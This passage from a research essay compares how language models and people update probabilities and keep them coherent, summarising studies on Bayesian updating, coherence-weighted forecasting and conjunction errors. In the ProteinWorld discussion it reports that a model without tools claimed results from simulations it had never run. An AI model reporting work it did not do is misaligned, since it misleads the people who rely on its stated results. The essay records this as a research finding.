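The left side is the update the model made, and the right side is the update its own probabilities imply. Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two over 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and preceding conversation. They tested five families of models trained only to predict text.

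| Model | Parameters (billions) | Updates in the right direction | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 64% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 68% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 74% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 75% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 74% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 76% | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Larger models came closer to Bayes' rule. Across all the models tested, the measure of closeness had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and it rose significantly with scores on four of six standard benchmarks.

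The correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, though. A model that always moved a tenth of the required distance would have a correlation of 1. The slope does measure size, and it was below 1 for every model. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 2.7, which takes a credence of 0.5 to 0.73 instead of 0.89.

Imran and colleagues don't know why all the models updated too little, but noise could explain much of it. If a model updated perfectly and the only error was random noise in the measured probabilities of the evidence, the slope would equal the square of the correlation. For the largest Qwen model that would be 0.55, not far above the actual slope of 0.48.

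Even a perfect text predictor could fail this test. The prompts put the author before the preference when measuring the probability of the evidence, and after it when measuring the updated probability of the author. If people write such sentences in one order more than the other, a model that has correctly learned this pattern will give probabilities that are inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

A different test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect future evidence to move her credence in a particular direction. Suppose the agent from the earlier example expects a favourable report with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Starting from a credence of 0.5, she gives a favourable report a probability of 0.6, and it would raise her credence to 0.667. She gives an unfavourable report a probability of 0.4, and it would lower her credence to 0.25. The weighted average of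 these two credences is $0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, which equals her starting credence. Mathematicians call this equality the martingale property.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, has this property. They showed models 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them continue the sequence. The continuation adds no information about the coin, so heads should on average be as common near its end as near its start. Most models passed for continuations of 25 tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins tested. Over 100 tosses, the frequency of heads drifted in more of the models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

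Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, but they also note that small lapses build up over long sequences. A model could therefore update properly almost all the time and still drift. If it strays from the task on 1% of tosses, 22% of its 25-toss continuations and 63% of its 100-toss continuations will contain a lapse.

Unlike in Imran and colleagues' experiment, more capable models didn't do better in this test. The largest GPT-3 model did better with the coins than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that further training to follow instructions may have harmed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All these models are now old, and none of them reasoned before answering.

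### Reasoning and tools

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models, starting with coherence. They asked three models for probabilities in 30 sets of related questions about future events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They therefore presented the evidence and asked for the updated probabilities in one conversation.

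Filbry and colleagues used two tasks to test updating. In Twenty Questions, a model has to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They applied Bayes' rule to the model's own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal, and compared the result with the model's stated probabilities. In ProteinWorld, a model has to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to, using up to six measurements. The prompt gives the starting credences and every probability needed, so Bayes' rule gives only one correct answer.

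Without reasoning, all five models tested moved far from the Bayesian answer on both tasks within a few steps. By the end, they assigned the truth a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or measurements.

Reasoning greatly improved the results of the three models that could use it. Their answers to the simple version of ProteinWorld were almost exactly right, with occasional arithmetic errors, and Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent for ten rounds of Twenty Questions. A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly stated this, but without tools it reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the Bayesian agent.

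The ProteinWorld results can't show that Bayes' rule is worth following. The Bayesian agent had the true probabilities, so the theorem already guaranteed that its updates would be the most accurate on average. Twenty Questions is a fairer test because applying Bayes' rule to a model's poor judgments could have made its guesses worse. It greatly improved the guesses of models without reasoning. But some of that gain may not come from the rule, because Filbry and colleagues obtained the Bayesian answer by asking the model about one clue at a time, which is easier than judging the whole history at once.

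### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that without such training, models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu (2025) trained models on the guesses of a Bayesian program.

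In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the model has to infer the user's fixed preferences from their earlier choices. One copy of Gemma 2 9B learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another learned from the flights the user chose.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the copy trained to imitate the Bayesian program made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers and about a third for the original model. When the imitator disagreed with the program, it also tended to favour the program's second choice over its third.

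Training on correct answers made a model less Bayesian than training on the program's guesses. After one or two rounds, the user often picks a flight that the evidence so far didn't favour, so the correct answer is partly noise, whereas the program's guess shows what a model could have inferred. With enough examples, the noise should average out.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for credences inside the models. They replaced part of a model's internal activity with activity typical of a particular preference, such as liking short flights, and checked whether its recommendations changed when the Bayesian program's would have. The imitator scored 77% on this test and the other copy 52%, close to chance. Inserting the imitator's activity into the other copy raised its score to 61%, and the reverse swap lowered the imitator's score to 61%.

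They then used probes to read each model's credences about the user and calculated the best recommendation from them. For the imitator, these calculated recommendations matched the Bayesian program's only 2 percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the other copy, the gain was 9 points, so it had information about the user that it wasn't using. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, the imitator's internal states are therefore better candidates for beliefs.

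### If training for success produced Bayesian updating

The imitator is Bayesian because its developers chose a Bayesian for it to copy. It would be more interesting if a system rewarded only for success came to follow Bayes' rule. Training keeps what works, so it would be natural to infer that the rule is a means to success. Anyone who accepts success as the goal would then have a reason to follow the rule.

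Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, come close to making this argument. Their Rationality Hypothesis (2023) is that suitably designed and trained language models may systematically display advanced rational skills. They think that the hypothesis, if true, could have normative as well as factual implications, since some rational practices might rest on elementary norms of language.

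They tested the hypothesis on 60 small models trained from scratch on an artificial language, in which every sentence ranks one of 200 objects above or below another. For each model, 15 simulated authors wrote 100,000 texts. Each author was consistent, but they disagreed with each other about parts of the ranking. A model's credence that a ranks below b was the probability it gave to "below" when that word was missing from the sentence.

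Learning to predict these texts didn't make the models coherent. Their credences in a statement and its negation summed to about 1, but their conditional credences broke the multiplication rule and depended on the order of earlier sentences. Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts starting from its strongest beliefs and train on the sentences in them that it was most confident in, mixed with some of the original texts. Most measures of coherence improved over 300 steps of this training.

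Finally, Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. While self-training continued, the models came to believe the new statement and moved their other credences towards the values given by Bayes' rule. They also changed conditional credences that should stay fixed under the rule, and Betz and Richardson call them at most "noisy Bayesian agents". Models trained on the new statement without self-training became badly incoherent.

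This is good evidence that coherence can arise without anyone stating the probability rules, but the coherence didn't come from training for success. The models that had only learned to predict were incoherent. Self-training rewards a model for agreeing with its own conclusions, whether or not they are true. Betz and Richardson exclude systems with built-in consistency checks because those can't show that rationality emerges from language. Self-training is less direct than such a check, but it still reinforces the consequences of a model's beliefs.

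In theory, training on text should produce some Bayesian behaviour. *Everything Is Prediction* explains that developers score each predicted word with the logarithmic rule, which is proper. If the texts come from many different sources, a model gets the best expected score by using Bayes' rule to infer from the words so far which source it is probably reading. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* makes the same connection by defining a Bayes-optimal predictor as the one with the lowest average regret over the training tasks, where regret is how far a predictor falls short of the best one for each task. Finding such behaviour in a trained model therefore confirms that the training worked, but it adds little support for Bayes' rule, because a proof had already shown the rule to be best for that goal.

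That proof concerns the average over the training texts, and a habit that improves that average can still cause errors elsewhere. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* discusses a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Only one decoding is right, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded sentence is. But suppose a wrong sentence is 100 times as common as the right one, and a model judges the coded text to be only 50 times as likely under the right decoding as under the wrong one, when the ratio should be infinite. Like the newspaper reader, the model would then apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give the right decoding a credence of only one third.

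Capable models may also update well for other reasons. Their training text includes explanations of probability, and the reasoning models in ProteinWorld wrote out Bayes' rule and applied it. This shows that they had learned a rule people already recommend, but it doesn't show that training selected the rule for its results. Developers may also reward the rule directly, by training models on probability exercises or by penalizing inconsistency, as LawZero proposes. Neither explanation fits Betz and Richardson's models, whose training texts never mention probability. Imran and colleagues' models could not write out a calculation and had no training beyond text prediction.

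For those models, size changes many things at once. Larger models contain more information about authors and predict text better, which could raise both their benchmark scores and their agreement with Bayes' rule without either causing the other. To show that updating contributes to success, researchers would have to change a model's updating and little else. Tsvilodub and colleagues took a step towards this by swapping internal activity, but they measured agreement with the Bayesian program, not success in predicting the user.

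If Bayesian updating in successful models supports the rule, then successful models that don't update this way should count against it. GPT-4, for example, was far more capable than GPT-3 but did worse with the coins. The successes give the rule little support if its defenders explain every failure by saying that the model hadn't learned to update properly, because then no result could have counted against the rule.

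### Comparing rules directly

Researchers can give simulated agents different updating rules and hold everything else fixed. The philosopher Igor Douven has compared Bayesian updating with a rule that gives extra credence to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. In his simulations of coin tossing, agents using this rule often became confident of the coin's true bias sooner than Bayesian agents did. He and Sylvia Wenmackers found that agents using the rule also did better than Bayesians when agents took account of one another's opinions.

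A small example shows how this can happen. A box contains coins that land heads 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. Two agents give each kind a credence of 1/3 and see one toss of a coin from the box. The Bayesian multiplies each credence by the probability of the result and rescales. The other agent does the same but adds 0.1 to the product for the best explanation before rescaling. If the coin lands heads, the Bayesian's credence in the 80% coin becomes 0.53 and the other agent's becomes 0.61. The table gives their average squared errors, summed over the three hypotheses, when the 20% and 80% coins are equally common.

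| Share of fair coins in the box | Bayesian, equal starting credences | Bonus for the best explanation | Bayesian, correct starting credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.627 | 0.674 | 0.580 |
| One third | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| One fifth | 0.555 | 0.534 | 0.525 |

When the mix of coins in the box matches the agents' starting credences, the Bayesian does better, as the theorem guarantees. But the agent that uses the bonus does better when fewer than about 29% of the coins are fair, only slightly below the third that both agents expected.

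A Bayesian would reply that the starting credences were at fault. An agent who knew that fair coins were rare would have started with less credence in them and beaten both of the others. Richard Pettigrew has defended Bayes' rule against Douven with arguments from expected accuracy and expected utility, where the expectations are also calculated from the agent's own credences.

The bonus makes things worse if half the coins are fair, so Douven can't defend it as a rule that works even when the agent doesn't know what is in the box. Anyone who recommends it must have some reason to expect biased coins, and the agent could have used that reason to set her starting credences.

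### Agents that distrust surprising evidence

Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated agents that reject evidence when it fits badly with what they believe. "Coherence" has a different meaning here. It is the degree to which statements support one another, so credences can obey all the probability rules and still have little of it. One of their measures divides the probability that several statements are all true by what that probability would be if they were independent:

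$$\frac{P(A_1, \ldots, A_n)}{P(A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_n)}.$$

Their main example has four statements: it is cloudy, it is raining, the sprinkler is on, and the grass is wet. The most probable combination is clouds, rain, no sprinkler and wet grass. Its probability is 0.324, compared with 0.113 if the four were independent. Its coherence is the ratio of these two numbers, about 2.9.

The agents know which events influence which, but have to learn the probabilities. In each of 50 rounds, they receive a batch of 100 observations and update their estimates. Ordinary agents accept every batch, while filtering agents reject any batch that would make the most probable combination less coherent. Some observations contain random errors or come from a biased source, such as a sprinkler factory that understates how often rain wets the grass.

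The table shows how much closer the filtering agents ended up to the true probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. A negative number means that filtering moved the agents further from the true probabilities.

| Problem with the evidence | Extent | Starting beliefs within 0.05 of the truth | Starting beliefs within 0.4 of the truth |
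|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 5% | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Random errors | 30% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Biased source | 5% | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Biased source | 30% | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The filter helps when errors are random and common, especially for agents who start close to the truth and have a lot to lose. Against a biased source, it is useless or mildly harmful. In some of those runs, ordinary agents moved toward the truth while filtering agents moved away from it, because the filter accepted biased batches and rejected sound ones.

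Trpin and Justin find both effects in the history of physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists distrusted the result because it clashed with relativity, and a faulty cable connection turned out to have caused it. But after Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge in 1913, physicists discounted more accurate measurements for years because they disagreed with his.

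The ordinary agents do worse than a rule that ignores evidence because, like the reader of the three newspapers, they update on a false assumption. They treat every observation as correct, even though 30% of the readings are wrong. A sprinkler that is on 30% of the time then appears to be on 42% of the time, since $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. An agent that knew the error rate could work back from 42% to 30% without rejecting any observations, so the result does not show that ignoring evidence is better than Bayesian updating.

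Trpin and Justin consider a related reply, based on the principle that an agent should use all its evidence. The filter seems to violate this principle, but they suggest that corrupted data perhaps should not count as evidence. A Bayesian can go further and say that the evidence is the fact that the instrument gave a particular reading. The agent can be certain of that fact even if the reading is wrong.

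This also explains the physicists' reaction in 2011. Suppose they assigned a probability of one in a million to neutrinos travelling faster than light, and one in ten thousand to a hidden fault that would produce the same reading. After the result, a fault would still be a hundred times as likely as faster-than-light neutrinos, so Bayes' rule leads to disbelief without any filter. Bayesian updating would also have kept physicists close to Millikan's value if they began with too much confidence in him.

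The reply assumes that the agent has the resources to represent the ways its evidence could be wrong. A bounded agent may do better with a filter that compares two numbers where random errors are common. Simulations like Trpin and Justin's can help identify the conditions in which the filter is better, as supporters of ecological rationality would recommend.

Even an agent that can do the full Bayesian calculation has to consider the right possibility. If the newspaper reader gives even odds that the three papers share a source, then with the report probabilities used earlier (0.8 for a true claim and 0.4 for a false one), three favourable reports raise her credence in the claim to 0.74. She can also learn whether the papers share a source, because papers that do always agree, while independent papers would all agree on only 40% of claims. After five claims on which all three agree, her credence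 in a shared source rises to 0.99. If she had started with no credence in a shared source, no amount of agreement could have changed that, and she would have kept counting every agency story as three independent reports.

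## How people differ from AI systems as test subjects

Psychologists had tested people against these standards for decades before anyone could test a language model, and many of the tests that researchers now run on models began as experiments on people. People clearly have beliefs, so there is little question that the standards apply to them.

### What incoherence costs people

Most of these experiments measured how often people break a rule. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for experiments that measured what people lose by breaking one. They began with money pumps, which exploit inconsistent preferences much as Dutch books exploit incoherent credences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where she started with less money. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on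 the subject, and none showed a person being continually exploited.

This is weaker evidence about credences than it seems, because the search paired "money pump" and "Dutch book" with words for transitivity. It would have missed an article about an experiment on people whose probabilities don't add up correctly, unless the article also discussed circular preferences.

Arkes and colleagues also searched for work on preference reversals. In a well-known example, one bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If someone prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5, a trader can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3, leaving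 her with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether preference reversals cost people money, and in those experiments people largely learned to avoid the loss. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In a third, people reversed their preferences about as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39% less.

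Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, but they add that this doesn't show that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure, or may have looked for it, found none and been unable to publish. The four experiments could even support consistency, since participants lost money when someone exploited their reversals, and most responded by becoming more consistent.

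Inconsistent behaviour can also be worthwhile. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, describe a shopper who compares only the first and last items in a long catalogue and takes the better one. If the publisher rearranges the catalogue, she may reverse her choice between the same two items, which breaks a standard axiom of rational choice. But she saves a lot of time. Berg and Gigerenzer ask whether the axiom or the behaviour is at fault. The answer depends partly on what the shopper would have found in the middle pages, so they need facts about catalogues, as well as the example, to challenge the axiom.

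### Whether coherent people know more

Incoherence might also do harm by making people less accurate. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested this in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*. At an economics conference, an interviewer asked men, almost all of them economists, about prostate cancer screening.

The interviewer said that 5% of men in their fifties have a positive result when they first take the screening test, and that 2.5% have cancer. He or she then asked how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to have a positive result. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two answers must be

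$$\frac{P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive})}{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{cancer})} = \frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{positive})} = \frac{2.5}{5} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Answers of 40% and 80% are therefore consistent, as are answers of 10% and 20%. Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with separate questions about an American man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7% in published estimates) and of dying from it (2.8%).

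The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy among 125 respondents was −0.042, practically zero. The 24 perfectly consistent respondents were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for the rest, although chance could explain that difference. Consistency also didn't predict who had taken the screening test.

The questions were separate, so the arithmetic that produced part of the correlation in Potash's experiment did not affect this one. But an economist could get the ratio right by noticing that 2.5 is half of 5, which requires no knowledge of cancer. The result shows that consistency on one question was a poor sign of knowledge about another. The sample was large enough to give a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of 1/3, but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

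Other researchers have found a connection between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, argue that some early studies missed it because they had too few participants and mismatched scores. The accuracy scores added up all errors, whereas the coherence scores let opposite errors cancel, so someone whose probabilities summed to 1.3 on one question and 0.7 on the next could have seemed perfectly coherent.

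Later studies used coherence to combine the answers of many people. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked 58 students for the probabilities of related statements on 60 topics. For example, they asked for the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The third probability should be the sum of the first two.

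Suppose one student answers 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, which is coherent, and another answers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The nearest coherent answers to the second student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, at a distance $\iota$ of about 0.35. After this correction, the plain average of the two students' probabilities for Armstrong is 0.6. A researcher can instead give each student a weight that shrinks as the distance grows, such as

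$$w = e^{-\beta \iota}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, the second student counts for 3% as much as the first, and the weighted average is 0.79, which is closer to the truth.

The accuracy theorem guarantees that the correction reduces each student's total squared error. Weighting has no such guarantee, so its success is an empirical finding. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports a test on nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by measures of their credibility improved accuracy beyond what correction alone achieved. According to Collins and colleagues, Mandel and others extended correction and weighting in 2018 to problems that call for Bayes' rule.

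Collins and colleagues explain the gains in two ways. On some problems, such as combining statistics about a disease and a test, a person must follow the rules of probability to get the right answer. On questions of fact, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon will give coherent and accurate answers, while someone guessing may give answers that are neither.

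If coherence is only a sign of knowledge, making an ignorant person coherent won't make her knowledgeable. It is also an unreliable sign. Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from six experiments and found that weighting people's judgments by their coherence could reduce accuracy, especially when the weighting strongly favoured the most coherent people. Weighting helped less when the questions were asked in a way that made coherence trivially easy. Coherence on one task was also only a limited predictor of accuracy on another, which fits the economists' result.

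### Why people's probabilities don't add up

Two leading accounts of human incoherence assume that a person has coherent credences but must estimate them by recalling examples. To judge the chance of rain, for instance, she recalls $N$ past days and counts the wet ones.

The computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts propose that she sometimes miscounts. If she misreads each remembered day with probability $d$, a credence of $\theta$ leads to an average answer of $(1-2d)\theta + d$. Zhu and Griffiths favour an alternative called the Bayesian sampler, which Zhu helped to develop. On this account she counts correctly but allows for the small size of her sample, as if she had also seen $\beta$ extra wet days and $\beta$ extra dry ones. Her average answer is then

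$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With eight remembered days and one extra day of each kind, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$. The noise account gives the same average if she misreads one day in ten. Either way, a credence of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a credence of 0.2 becomes 0.26. The accounts differ on whether she is making a mistake. Misreading a day is a mistake, but if she can recall only eight days and all of them were wet, answering 90% instead of 100% is sensible.

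Suppose her credences are 0.5 in rain, 0.2 in wind without rain, and therefore 0.7 in rain or wind. Her average answers will be 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, so the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third. The distortions cancel when a rule has the same number of probabilities on each side. People's answers show this pattern, and so did those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of LLaMA 2 when Zhu and Griffiths asked them about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. The models' repeated answers also varied most when their average was near 0.5, as people's do.

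The pattern in the sums is weak evidence for either account, because any tendency to move answers towards 0.5 would produce it. Zhu and Griffiths note that even someone who always answered 0.5 would show it. They prefer the Bayesian sampler for language models because they see a parallel between predicting text and Bayesian inference about what produced the text. This is a conjecture, and it is unclear what in a model would correspond to the remembered days.

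Both accounts also imply that the answers for a statement and its negation sum to 1 on average. For example, a credence of 0.9 in rain becomes 0.82, and one of 0.1 in no rain becomes 0.18. So neither explains why Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to far less than 1 on average.

### People and models on the same questions

GPT-5, a newer model, showed a different pattern of errors from people in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The study used data from 553 Americans who had each answered 78 questions shortly before the 2020 presidential election about how likely Donald Trump or Joe Biden was to win particular states, separately and in combination. For each participant, the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state.

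A single conjunction error means rating "A and B" more probable than one of its parts, and a double error means rating it more probable than both. A disjunction error means rating "A or B" less probable than one or both of its parts.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgments with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction judgments with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
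| Share of those errors that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 1 of the two candidates' chances in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5's result in the last row may reflect consistency with numbers already in the prompt more than coherent credences. Imannezhad and colleagues included GPT-5's seven most recent questions and answers in each prompt, and the six questions about single states came first. So when GPT-5 answered about the second candidate in a state, the prompt still contained its answer about the first. People also had these questions close together, and their answers were still far from summing to 1. But Li and colleagues, who asked every question separately, found much more incoherence in Qwen.

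People who made large conjunction errors were no more prone than others to disjunction errors, but for GPT-5 the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues note that this fits an early model based on quantum probability, in which judging one event changes how a person judges the next. They warn that the correlation may be a by-product of GPT-5's low error rates.

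A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 applies a rule of probability: the chance of A plus the chance of B equals the chance of "A and B" plus the chance of "A or B". Suppose it gives 0.55 to A, 0.95 to B and 0.58 to "A and B", which is at least 0.03 too high. Applying the rule, it would give 0.92 to "A or B", which is at least 0.03 too low. Each conjunction error would then produce a disjunction error of the same size.

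GPT-5 had probably seen the 2020 election results in training. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates and 100 of the participant descriptions. GPT-5's conjunction errors fell to 12.9%, so knowledge of the results doesn't explain why it made fewer errors than people.

Models also distribute their probabilities differently from people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected 210 everyday inferences, such as inferring "Traffic was worse than usual" from "There was an accident on the highway". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each one was on a scale from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times. People gave many intermediate answers, but the models rarely chose the middle of the scale, which is the opposite of the pull towards 0.5 in the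 sampling and noise accounts. The models' repeated ratings almost never varied as much as the ratings of different people.

The comparison of variation is uneven because the human answers came from different people, while each set of model answers came from one model. One person answering the same question 30 times might give less varied answers than 30 different people. Pooling the answers of all eight models is closer to sampling a group of people, and this brought the distribution nearer to the human one, but a gap remained.

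Kamath and colleagues see the models' preference for extreme answers as a sign of overconfidence. But these inferences have no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether people or models are better calibrated. A comparison of overconfidence needs questions with known answers, and the choice of questions affects people's results as well as models'. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting found that people were overconfident on a selected set of general-knowledge questions but hardly at all when they compared the populations of randomly chosen German cities. The selection of questions for Humanity's Last Exam has a similar effect on models' results. ConfidenceBench gave people and models the same questions, but its human result comes from a single volunteer.

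Comparisons of updating are also difficult because people and models may start with different credences. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied a game in which a player sees up to four numbers between 1 and 100 and judges which others belong to the same concept. They compared the players with a Bayesian program that considers rules, such as multiples of 5, and ranges, such as 10 to 20. The average divergence from the program, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for OpenAI's o1-mini, which is now well out of date. After one example, o1-mini usually accepted little besides that number.

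A player who had no starting credences and considered only how well each concept fits the example would behave this way. If the game draws examples at random from the concept, the number 15 has a probability of 1/20 under "multiples of 5", 1/11 under "10 to 20", and 1 under "only 15". A version of the program without starting credences matched o1-mini best, with a divergence of 0.42. But earlier researchers had already shown that the full program captures human judgments, so people unsurprisingly came closer to it. A model with different starting credences could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still diverge from the program.

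Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with a known best strategy. There are four buttons, and each press produces red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the biased one. Each button starts with a probability of 0.25. If a player presses one and gets red, its probability rises to

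$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.375,$$

and if she gets green, it falls to 0.0625. The best strategy is to keep pressing the most probable button available and to name the most probable one at the end. It wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini.

Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into losses from pressing the wrong buttons and losses from drawing the wrong conclusions. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose buttons less well than people. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Bayes' rule governs what a player should conclude from a result but not which button to press, so a researcher who looked only at games won might mistake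 a model's poor button choices for poor updating.

### What carries over from people to models

A person who has just given Trump a 60% chance of winning a state will probably remember that number when an interviewer asks about Biden. Psychologists can put other questions in between, as Karvetski and colleagues did in one of their two experiments, but they can't make the person forget the first answer. With a model, a researcher can start a new conversation for every question. This strengthens a test of compliance, since the model can't make its answers agree by copying an earlier number. The researcher can also repeat a question many times to separate random variation from lasting conflict between answers, as Potash did.

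Using separate conversations weakens the evidence for incoherence in one respect. If a model's credences are specific to a conversation, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggest they might be, two conversations that disagree may be more like two people who disagree than like one incoherent person. The researcher can check this by asking the questions both in the same conversation and in separate ones.

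Test results are weaker evidence if an AI system saw the test in training. The Linda the bank teller problem appears in so many books and articles that a model could avoid the conjunction fallacy there and still commit it elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues adapted their sentences from a 2011 dataset that was probably in the training text of most of the models. When researchers test whether coherence leads to better results, a model that remembers the outcomes can make coherence seem to have helped when it did nothing. People may know a famous puzzle too, but few have read thousands of discussions of it. Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing situations or asking about events that happened after training ended. They can also train small models on text they control, as Betz and Richardson did, whereas they could not control everything a person has read.

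Models and people also have different limits on computation. Arkes and colleagues argue that people cannot be fully consistent. Someone who has 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which form 4,498,500 pairs. If she checked one pair a second for eight hours a day, she would need about 156 days. (Arkes and colleagues say more than six years, which appears to be a mistake.) A computer could check that many pairs quickly, but the whole set may be inconsistent even if every pair is consistent. Making a large network of probabilities consistent is hard for machines too, and no known method is fast in every case.

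Models are better subjects than people for testing whether coherence is worth the reasoning it takes. A researcher can change how much the same model is allowed to reason and measure the effect on its coherence and accuracy. Hurrying a person also limits reasoning, but it may make the person anxious or careless. However, a shortcut that suits people because they can hold only a few things in mind may not suit a model with a long document in its prompt. Researchers therefore can't rely on evidence for ecological rationality in people and have to gather it again for models.

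Participants in the trading experiments changed their behaviour after losing money. A language model usually keeps the same parameters from one conversation to the next. It may adjust if its losses appear in the prompt, but a new conversation starts without them unless its developers have given it a memory. A trader who found an incoherent pair of prices could exploit every copy of the model until the developers fixed it. Nothing in the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested would stop the same trade from working again. The most reassuring finding about people, that they learn to avoid such losses, therefore doesn't apply to these models. This helps experimenters, because the model won't correct the fault while they are measuring the losses it causes.

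The greatest advantage of testing AI models is that researchers can retrain them as an experiment. Berg and colleagues could only compare economists who happened to be consistent with others who weren't, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways. With a model, researchers can start from two identical copies, train only one for coherence, and compare their accuracy, as Dragonevskiy did. The training may change something besides coherence, but training another copy differently can help check for that.

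Independent subjects are harder to count among AI systems than among people. The same parameters produce every conversation with a model, so fifty conversations are not equivalent to fifty people. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so a pattern across eight models may have a single cause. Psychologists have found conjunction errors in many different populations, but a result about one model may not hold for its successor. That makes it weaker support for any general claim about a standard such as coherence.

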